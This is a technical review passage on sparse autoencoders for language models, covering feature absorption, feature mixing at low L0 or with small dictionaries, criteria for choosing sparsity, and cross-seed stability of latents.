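The SAE in the worked case could have met its sparsity budget in another way, with one of two dictionary latents pointing along A and the other along A + B. One latent is then enough to reconstruct each input with zero error. But A's latent no longer fires on inputs that contain both A and B. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described this problem and named it feature absorption.

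Absorption arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues prove that it saves latent activity at no cost in reconstruction. They let the latent for B contain a share δ of A, and let A's latent fire more weakly by the same share whenever B is present. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, while the total activity is

P(A and B) × (2 − δ) + P(A alone)

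With the probabilities in the worked example, this is 0.5 without absorption and 0.4 with full absorption, so any penalty on activity, however small, favours absorption.

A weaker form of absorption still appeared in another synthetic test, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) states that training recovers features stably when switching one off leaves the range of values of the others unchanged. A hierarchy violates this condition because the specific feature cannot be active when the general one is off.

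The clearest example comes from an SAE with an L0 of 59 in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction matched the first-letter direction only about a fifth as closely as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the first-letter direction. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the first-letter component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

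They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in sparser SAEs and those with larger dictionaries. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the words whose first letter a trained classifier could detect. The measure probably undercounts, since it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly. Karvonen and colleagues also found less absorption at higher L0, but raising L0 does not eliminate it. This matters most for someone who relies on a latent to catch every instance of something, such as deceptive behaviour, because looking only at the inputs on which the latent fires will not reveal the ones it missed.

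### Dictionaries with too few latents

Having too few latents in the dictionary, which is a separate setting from L0, also causes mixing. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied SAEs with one latent and two features. In a case with the same probabilities as the worked case above, the loss was again lowest for a mixture, because the error is the same whether the SAE has only one latent or may use only one.

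The single-latent tests also support the explanation that offsets absorb independent features. When the two features were independent, the latent learned only A, and the decoder's offset included B at a strength of 0.2, equal to B's frequency. Positively correlated features mixed under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one, because a latent that also responds to B fires more often. A stronger penalty did not prevent mixing when B occurred only with A or when the features were anti-correlated, because mixing does not make the latent fire more often in those cases.

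To look for the same effect in language models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued the training and measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones. Old latents that contained no trace of the new features should have moved no more than by chance. In one SAE, a new latent came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. This sign of mixing was much stronger in narrow dictionaries, but it remained even at 65,536 latents.

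L0 and dictionary size therefore pull against each other:

| Problem | Reconstruction error | Worse with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixing from a low L0 | Lower than with correct latents | Lower L0 |
| Mixing in a narrow dictionary | Lower than with correct latents | Fewer latents |
| Absorption | Unchanged | Lower L0, more latents |

Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption but increases mixing. Matryoshka SAEs also have less absorption and more mixing, because their inner dictionaries are narrow. In a small synthetic hierarchy, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the usual weight in training made the two errors nearly cancel, but one weight cannot balance them for all features.

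The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. Some mixing remained at that L0 because the other 25 features had no latents of their own.

### What a correct L0 cannot fix

The 50-feature experiment may overstate how much a correct L0 helps, because the features were also perpendicular and each had a latent available. The SynthSAEBench data are less idealized, and the SAEs there had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, on the assumption that language models also have more features than any SAE has latents. None of the five designs fully recovered the features at any L0 from 15 to 45, a range that includes the true value of 34. The best design reached only about 0.88 on a score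 that combines missed and false firings, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations. At higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when the features were absent.

In all these synthetic data, activations are sums of a few feature directions. SAEs that fail under these ideal conditions are unlikely to do better in language models. The finding that the right L0 yields the right features is harder to extend to language models, because it requires a true L0 to exist. Some concepts in language models do not correspond to single directions, and the correlations and hierarchies in the synthetic data are guesses about real ones. Shi and colleagues add that a dictionary can differ from the features that generated the data and still describe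 the model correctly. If a model stored "short" and its first letter as one direction, a latent with that direction would not be a mistake.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat L0 as the analyst's choice rather than something to discover. In one of their synthetic tests, an SAE with an adaptive version of the lasso penalty settled close to the true sparsity whatever the penalty weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso praised the same behaviour in JumpReLU SAEs, but Chaudhry and colleagues counted it as a drawback because they want to be able to vary the sparsity. Choosing the sparsity is reasonable for someone who wants a readable summary, but the experiments on mixing show that the choice also changes what the latents mean, so lowering L0 to shorten an explanation may also change the parts it is made of.

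## Can the right sparsity of an autoencoder be found without known features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true features in their synthetic experiments, but an analyst working on a language model has only its activations and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on them. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose L0 from these alone.

### Similarity between latents

If a low L0 makes many latents pick up parts of the same common feature, they point in more similar directions than they should. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this as a warning sign. Their measure, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, is

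c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 or −1 for parallel ones. The analyst trains SAEs at many values of L0 and looks for the lowest c.

Their proof that mixing raises c is short. Suppose the true features are perpendicular, and latent i contains its own feature fᵢ plus an amount γᵢ of a shared feature g:

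dᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

The cosine between latents i and j is then γᵢγⱼ. Without mixing, every cosine is zero, so c is zero. Once two latents contain some of g, c is positive, even if some components are negative, because c uses absolute values.

The proof works in only one direction, so a low c does not show that the latents match the features. In Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, a dictionary of random directions would have a c of about 0.017. A dictionary made of 14 copies of 2,304 perpendicular directions would be useless, yet its c would be about 0.0004. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce either dictionary, so c can still help compare SAEs within one sweep. But some features may have similar directions, which would raise c even in a correct dictionary.

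The average can also hide mixing that affects only some latents. If every latent in Gemma contained a shared feature with γ = 0.2, c would rise from about 0.017 to 0.040. If only a tenth of the latents contained it, 1% of pairs would share it, and c would rise by less than 2%.

On the synthetic data with 50 features, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap. For SAEs with only 25 latents, c was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, where the latents were also cleanest.

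### Sweeps on two language models

To check the measure on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared it with sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled concept. For example, given texts labelled as French or not French, researchers pick the latents, perhaps 16, that best separate the two groups, fit a simple classifier to those latents alone, and score it on new texts. The score is usually F1, which combines missed and false detections into a number between 0 and 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues with more than 100 such tasks.

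They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and then compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU SAEs on another layer of Gemma:

| Model and layer | SAE | How c varied with L0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1b, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, with an elbow near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Steep rise below about 200, long shallow stretch above it |
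| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum near 250 to 300 |

The elbow is the point just before c rises steeply as L0 falls. In these sweeps, sparse probing worked best at the elbow. Since c and probing use different information, this is good evidence that a lower L0 damages the latents. The evidence for an exact optimum is weaker. In layer 5 of Gemma, the lowest c was in the shallow stretch, not at the elbow, so taking the minimum, which worked on synthetic data, would have led to a different L0 from the one that matched the probing results. An analyst without labels would have to judge the elbow by eye. L0 also had a modest effect on probing, with the F1 score in layer 12 of Gemma varying by less than 0.1 over the whole range.

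Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using c mainly to rule out values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low, and combining it with other tests.

Even this limited use matters, because most of the public SAEs that were checked had an L0 below 100, while the analysis of layer 12 of Gemma suggests 200 to 250. The best L0 would probably be lower for a dictionary with far fewer than 32,768 latents. An L0 of 200 also exceeds the rough limit from regression, which is about 110 active features for 32,768 latents, so even an SAE with the correct directions might activate some wrong latents.

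New methods often take L0 from older SAEs. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published SAE, replaces its activation function with a trainable one, and holds L0 at the original value while improving the reconstruction. If the original L0 was too low, the new SAE has the same problem. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs. It chooses the penalty weight that gives the highest score for latents responding to a single concept, as long as the reconstruction is no worse than without the penalty. But this search runs separately for each number of active latents, k, so it does not choose k.

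### What labels add, and what they leave out

Sparse probing measures how well an SAE's latents correspond to recognisable concepts, which analysts want, but it can only test concepts that people have already labelled. SAEs are partly meant to find features that nobody has listed, and these do not affect the score. If unlisted features are rarer or weaker than the labelled ones, a different L0 may suit them better. The score also depends on how many latents the classifier may use, because a concept split among ten latents could score well with a limit of 16 and badly with a limit of one.

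An analyst with suitable labels can choose L0 by probing and use c as a check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think c is most useful where no labelled benchmarks exist, such as for models trained on biological or chemical data.

They also tried to use c to adjust L0 during training, which would avoid training many SAEs. Every 100 steps, their procedure estimates how c responds to a change in L0 and moves L0 in the direction that lowers c. It starts from a high L0, because an SAE may not recover from a period at a low one, and it is biased slightly towards lower L0 so that it can cross ranges where c is flat. This worked very well on synthetic data. On language models, the procedure's own settings, of which there are several, needed a lot of tuning, because c is noisy, reacts slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat just above the best L0.

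### One cut-off for very different latents

All these sweeps search for a single best L0. But L0 is the sum of how often each latent fires, so it can be correct while some latents fire too often and others too rarely.

A BatchTopK SAE is especially prone to this because, after training, it applies the same cut-off to every latent. Suppose one feature usually has a strength of 10, but interference from other features can give its latent a score of up to 4 when the feature is absent. A second feature usually has a strength of 3, with interference of up to 1. The first latent needs a cut-off between 4 and 10 and the second needs one between 1 and 3, so no single cut-off works for both.

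Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this in layer 12 of Gemma. They took the inner product of each latent's direction with many activations. If a latent represents one rare feature, most of these products should be close to zero, while a latent that mixes several features should give larger positive and negative values. The products were widely spread at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much more concentrated at 200. At 750, the peak around zero was even narrower, but a separate hump of large positive values appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

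JumpReLU SAEs should have less of this problem because each latent has its own threshold. At high L0, they did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing, and c rose much less. Their thresholds also varied more from latent to latent as L0 increased. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the two designs are also trained differently.

### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender lists which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy, an idea known as minimum description length. With m latents and B bits for each value, one activation takes at most about

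L0 × (B + log₂ m)

bits, because identifying one latent among m takes log₂ m bits. The cost of sending the dictionary itself is negligible when there are many activations.

They apply the formula to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A public SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text would have an L0 of 1, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits for it, nearly all to identify the latent. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms instead of adding them.) The SAE loses some information, unlike the two alternatives, but the comparison shows how this criterion can rule out a dictionary that is too sparse, whereas minimising L0 alone would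 favour it.

Description length can also prevent some unnecessary splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs, and an SAE could have either two latents, one for each, or three, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0, because one latent is enough when both features are present. To compare description lengths, count the bits needed to state whether each latent is on:

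| How A and B occur | Two latents | Three latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently (together on 1% of inputs) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Often together (on 5% of inputs) | 0.94 bits | 0.86 bits |

The criterion selects the two real features when they are independent but the three-way split when they are correlated. The shortest description therefore does not always use the model's features.

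To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues set the largest acceptable error. They then train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values that meet this limit, round the latents' values as coarsely as the limit allows, and pick the SAE that gives the shortest description of the data. On images of handwritten digits, the chosen SAE had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. The latents of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits from the training set, and those of denser SAEs represented small fragments. The strokes are easier to interpret, but nobody knows the true features of these images.

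Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method cannot choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it needs SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error and changing L0 changes the error. With m fixed, the formula favours the lowest L0 that meets the error limit the analyst chose. It can also favour a mixed dictionary over the correct one. In the synthetic data with 50 features, the mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, so it would meet an error limit of 3. The correct dictionary would need an L0 of about 7 to meet the same limit, and would therefore have a longer description.

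### Setting the count for each input

Another approach is to let the number of active latents follow from each activation. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use the length of the activation to decide. If an activation x is a sum of unit directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, then

‖x‖² = (sum of all zᵢ²) + (sum of zᵢzⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all i ≠ j)

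When the directions are perpendicular, the second sum is zero, so the squared strengths add up to the squared length of x. The paper's SAE, top-AFA, activates the strongest latents until their squared strengths reach roughly this total. An extra loss term penalises any mismatch.

The paper proves a bound on the mismatch, but the bound has an upper limit only if the largest cosine between any two of the h directions is below 1/(h − 1). For the paper's GPT-2 SAEs, with 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, that threshold is about 0.00008, while the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.036. The approximation may still be good in practice. If the overlaps are random, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical discrepancy is about 5%. But if active features overlap systematically, the discrepancy can be much larger. With 50 active features of strength 1 and an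 average cosine of 0.02, the squared length is 99 instead of 50, so the rule would aim for almost twice as much latent activity as there should be.

Top-AFA reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK in two of the three GPT-2 layers tested. It did so only with the extra loss term, and it did worse than TopK when that term's weight differed from 1/32. Lee and colleagues could not explain why. The method thus removes the need to choose k but adds a weight that also needs tuning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the resulting L0 seems much higher than most researchers consider practical.

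Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, use a function called sparsemax. It gives each latent a score sᵢ and a weight

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0)

with the threshold τ set for each input so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, τ is 1.4, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Only two latents are active. If the first score were 3.0, only the first would be. Wang and colleagues interpret the number of active latents as a measure of how complex the input is.

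But the number of active latents also depends on the scale of the scores. If all three scores are ten times smaller, τ is −0.19 and all three latents are active. Training sets the scale only to minimize reconstruction error, which can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the correct one. Sparsemax removes the sparsity setting, but nothing in the method directs it towards the true number of features.

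On activations from an image model, the sparsemax SAE used 24 latents on average. Wang and colleagues suggest using this number as k in other SAEs, and they tested this by retraining TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 24 instead of the usual 32. They then classified images of food using each class's 1, 5, 10 or 50 most frequent latents, or all of them. BatchTopK improved in all five tests, mostly by small amounts. TopK improved in three, but its accuracy with a single latent fell from 8.6% to 1.0%. They compared 24 only with 32, so another value, such as 16 or 20, might have worked better still.

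### When the penalty hardly changes L0

JumpReLU training comes closest to finding the right L0 by itself, at least on synthetic data, where a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 near the true value of 11. This is probably because leaving out a real feature greatly increases the error, while adding a twelfth latent to an input with 11 features barely reduces it. Any penalty between these two changes in error therefore leads to about the same L0.

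If a language model has many features of gradually decreasing strength, there is no such gap, and each increase in the penalty would remove a few more features. Dense signals cause the same difficulty in regression. Even in synthetic data, L0 does not always settle at the right value. On a larger set with a true L0 of 34, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could train JumpReLU SAEs at L0 targets from 15 to 45 by using an automatic controller to adjust the penalty.

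### One dictionary for several budgets

If no criterion gives a single answer, an analyst might prefer a dictionary that works at many values of L0. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, propose HierarchicalTopK. For each activation, it computes a reconstruction from the strongest latent, another from the strongest two, and so on up to K. Training minimises the average error of all K reconstructions:

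(1/K) × (‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

The user can then choose any number of latents up to K after training. Someone who wants a readable summary can shorten the explanation from 100 latents to 20 without changing what those 20 mean, whereas a separately trained sparser SAE would have a different dictionary.

Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and K = 128. It reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. It scored almost the same at 128 as at 32 on an automated test of how well descriptions predicted when latents fire, while the separately trained SAEs scored lower at 128. Computing the error at only every eighth count worked just as well.

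The training objective may make mixing worse, though. It averages over 128 reconstructions, including ones from only one, two or three latents, and any reconstruction that uses fewer latents than there are active features encourages mixing. If about 200 features are active at once, all 128 do this. Balagansky and colleagues did not measure mixing directly, and the automated description test is weak evidence against it, since SAEs with nearly random directions have scored almost as well as normal ones on a similar test.

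Matryoshka SAEs vary the size of the dictionary instead of the number of active latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, extend them to keep some latents the same across sparsity levels. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and estimated how much each latent in its innermost dictionary affected the model's prediction of the next token. They kept the smallest group of latents that accounted for 90% of the total effect, froze its encoder weights, reset everything else and trained again. They repeated this for seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. New SAEs built around these 197 latents at different sparsity levels improved on several standard measures.

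This shows that a shared core is compatible with different values of L0. But the core was the same at every level because Martin-Linares and Ling froze it, so the result does not show that SAEs trained separately would find those latents. They also ran all seven rounds at a single sparsity setting, and a different setting might have produced a different core.

### Testing the criteria on known features

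Researchers can test such criteria on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger synthetic data set. They can train SAEs at many values of L0, choose one using a criterion that ignores the known features, and check whether its latents match those features better than the other SAEs' latents do.

The benchmark's true L0 is 34, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of about 25 seemed to suit most of the SAEs, probably because their 4,096 latents can represent only some of the features. So even if we knew how many features a language model uses on a typical token, that number would not be the right L0 for an SAE with too few latents.

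The best L0 also depends on what counts as a good match. The benchmark scores the latents' directions separately from whether they fire on the right inputs, and one score can improve while the other gets worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more, the directions became more accurate in every type of SAE, but the firing became less accurate. Strong examples make a direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to tell from interference. Raising L0 leads to fewer missed firings but more false ones, so the best value also depends on which error is worse.

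SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs performing well despite poor reconstruction, which is a reason to trust it for comparing SAE designs. Transferring a particular L0 from it to a real model is harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length of its activations to those of a small language model, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how much hierarchy would be realistic.

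The benchmark can also match a real model in one property but differ in another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. An SAE with 32,768 latents would then have one latent for about every 30,000 features, while the benchmark has one for every four. The best L0 depends on this ratio and on how often each feature is active. The researchers had to choose these frequencies themselves, and choosing realistic ones would require already knowing how many features are active in a real model.

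## Does reproducibility across training runs identify the right sparsity?

An analyst who knows none of the true features can still retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from another random start and check which latents recur. A latent that recurs is at least not an accident of one run. This property, called cross-seed stability, resembles the selection probability in stability selection. In practice, using it to choose L0 favours very sparse settings, and probably not because their latents are closer to the model's features.

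### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial random weights. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match each latent with one in the other SAE so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They did this once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

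Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine smaller SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear and accurate descriptions, so a good description does not show that another run would find the same latent. They concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

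Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability separately for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token. They took one SAE as the reference and looked for its latents in the other 95. The reappearance probability of a latent is

p̂ = (number of other SAEs that contain a match) / 95

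where a match is any latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. Unlike Paulo and Belrose, they allowed two latents to match the same one, but a strict one-to-one rule gave almost identical results. They called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average p̂ was about 0.75.

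### What the stable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off randomly chosen latents and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures. This shows that the unstable latents contribute little, but they could still be real features, since a real feature can have a small effect.

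Unstable latents tend to detect word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often detect constructions such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatically written descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

A control experiment provides the strongest evidence that stability measures something real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of matching thresholds, although many latents' descriptions still scored highly. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a failure that automated descriptions don't. But choosing L0 means comparing SAEs trained on the same working model, and the experiment does not test whether stability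 can distinguish between those.

### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear even when two runs have found the same structure. Suppose that one SAE has three latents along perpendicular axes, and another has three latents with these coordinates on the same axes:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

These directions are also perpendicular unit vectors that span the same three-dimensional space. But no latent in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so all six would count as unmatched.

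Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones, roughly 60 to 65% of the 768 available compared with 80%. The main directions of this subspace in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well, although two subspaces this large would overlap considerably by chance. Chance would not explain why a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on the others.

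Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. With eight features active on each input, SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Different runs still found the same plane. They do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way, but the example shows that low stability can mean that single latents are the wrong unit for describing part of the activations, rather than that L0 is wrong.

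### Stability falls as more latents are allowed

When Gerasimov and colleagues varied k, the number of active latents, reconstruction improved as k rose, but fewer latents were stable:

| k | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| 48 | 88% | 56% | 8% |
| 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) extended the range of k on Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents at each k and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents were dead (they never fired), but this explains only part of the drop, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable. Longer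 training did not help, as the stable share stayed near zero from 50 million tokens to 1 billion.

Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher k. Choosing the k with the most stable latents would give 32 for GPT-2 and 64 for Pythia-70M, the lowest value tested for each model. Neither study found a peak that could mark the right value. Tests with labelled concepts suggested an L0 of around 200 for Gemma 2 2B, though the best values for GPT-2 and Pythia-70M may be lower because they are smaller models.

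The trend is also much weaker for other designs. In JumpReLU SAEs, the stable share was 62% at an L0 of 29 and 60% at an L0 of 93. SAEs with an L1 penalty had the highest stable share, 81% at an L0 of 62, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar L0. Choosing by stability would therefore favour the design with the poorest reconstruction.

Studies disagree on that ranking. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK more consistent. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

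No particular level of stability indicates the right sparsity, because stability depends heavily on how the SAEs are trained. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, studied the same layer of Pythia-70M as Lim and colleagues, using TopK SAEs with k from 40 to 320. Fewer than 2% of live latents were shared across three runs. Their matching rule was stricter than Lim and colleagues' because it also compared the encoders, but fewer than 10% had a match even when only decoder directions were compared. Adding a small penalty on the SAE's weights raised the shared portion to about 35%, and it was highest at k = 40, again the lowest value tested. The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, so some of the gain probably came from the smaller dictionary.

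*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes another change to training, which fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. With k held at 20, this made the dictionaries from separate runs more similar and nearly eliminated dead latents.

### Why a mixed latent can come back every time

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents makes runs agree because it leaves training fewer alternatives. But a tighter limit can also make runs agree on a wrong answer, because a low L0 pushes every run toward mixing features.

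In the earlier example with two features and one active latent, the error is lowest when feature A's latent tilts about 17° towards feature B. The error has no other minimum between the two features, so training from different starts should lead to the same tilt. The resulting latents would have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and only 0.96 with A. By the usual test they would be perfectly stable, although all of them are mixed. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with five features, the SAE similarly drifted towards mixed latents even when it started from the correct ones.

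A theorem in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, generalizes this logic. It states that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it will learn the same latents, provided that training finds the best solution and all the best solutions have the same latents. The theorem does not require those latents to be true features. If k is too low and a single mixed dictionary has the lowest error, the theorem implies that both SAEs will learn that dictionary.

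The matching threshold also hides mixing of features. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 share only 49% of their squared length, so a latent could be about half some other feature, by that measure, and still match a latent that represents a single feature.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a real example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, one latent detected words starting with "ab". Measured against the latents of an SAE with 131,072 latents, its direction was 0.85 times the direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for words starting with "a". If those two directions are nearly perpendicular, as related directions in the larger SAE tend to be, the mixed latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the larger SAE's "ab"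 latent and easily counts as a match.

Peng and colleagues explain that the small SAE mixed related features in one latent because this is efficient when the dictionary or k is too small. One latent can then represent what would otherwise take two. In the middle-sized SAEs, no single latent fired on all words starting with "a", although smaller and larger SAEs had one. This gap disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised k in the smaller SAEs to the value used in the largest, so the low k was probably the main cause.

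Two other findings fit the idea that mixed latents are reproducible, but neither proves it. Jedryszek and Crook measured the average similarity between latents within one SAE, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat as a warning sign of mixing when it is high. For live latents in the SAEs with a weight penalty, it was 0.042 at k = 40 and 0.028 at k = 320, so the most reproducible setting, k = 40, also showed more of this warning sign. Lim and colleagues found that the best single predictor of a latent's stability was its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They had expected the opposite and suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts. Mixing could also explain the crowding, because latents that all contain part of a common feature point in more similar directions.

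Mixing may not always be reproducible. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, SAEs that trained for a time at a very low L0 remained stuck with wrong latents even after L0 rose to the correct value. If training at a low L0 can get stuck in many different wrong solutions, different runs may learn different mixed latents.

Song and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They generated synthetic data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained five TopK SAEs with k set to the true value. During training, the average similarity between matched latents from different runs rose together with their similarity to the true features, and both ended near 0.97. Agreement between runs is therefore a good substitute for the truth when k is correct. Researchers would have to compare the same two measures at lower and higher values of k to learn whether agreement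 can also reveal that k is wrong. If the runs matched each other more closely than they matched the true features at a low k, they would probably be mixing features in the same way.

The theorem that Song and colleagues rely on suggests that allowing too few active latents affects agreement between runs differently from allowing too many. Two dictionaries that both reconstruct sufficiently varied data exactly, with k active latents per input, must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. This holds only if no activation can be built from k latents in two different ways. When k is too low, exact reconstruction is impossible, so the theorem cannot be used to predict whether runs will agree. When k is more than half the number of dimensions, the theorem's condition always fails, because two sets of k latents then have more directions than there are dimensions, and those directions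 cannot all be linearly independent.

For Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, the limit is k = 256, the same value at which Lim and colleagues saw stability collapse. They tested only three values, so the match may be a coincidence. A collapse in stability is still a reasonable warning that k is too high, but high stability is not evidence that k is high enough.

### Why the bound from stability selection does not carry over

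It is tempting to apply the bound from stability selection, q²/((2π − 1)p), to SAEs. For the GPT-2 SAEs, the number of latents in each run, q, is 16,384 and the cut-off π is 0.95. Suppose that p, the number of possible latents that training could find, is 50,000. The bound on the expected number of false latents is then

16,384² / (0.9 × 50,000) ≈ 6,000

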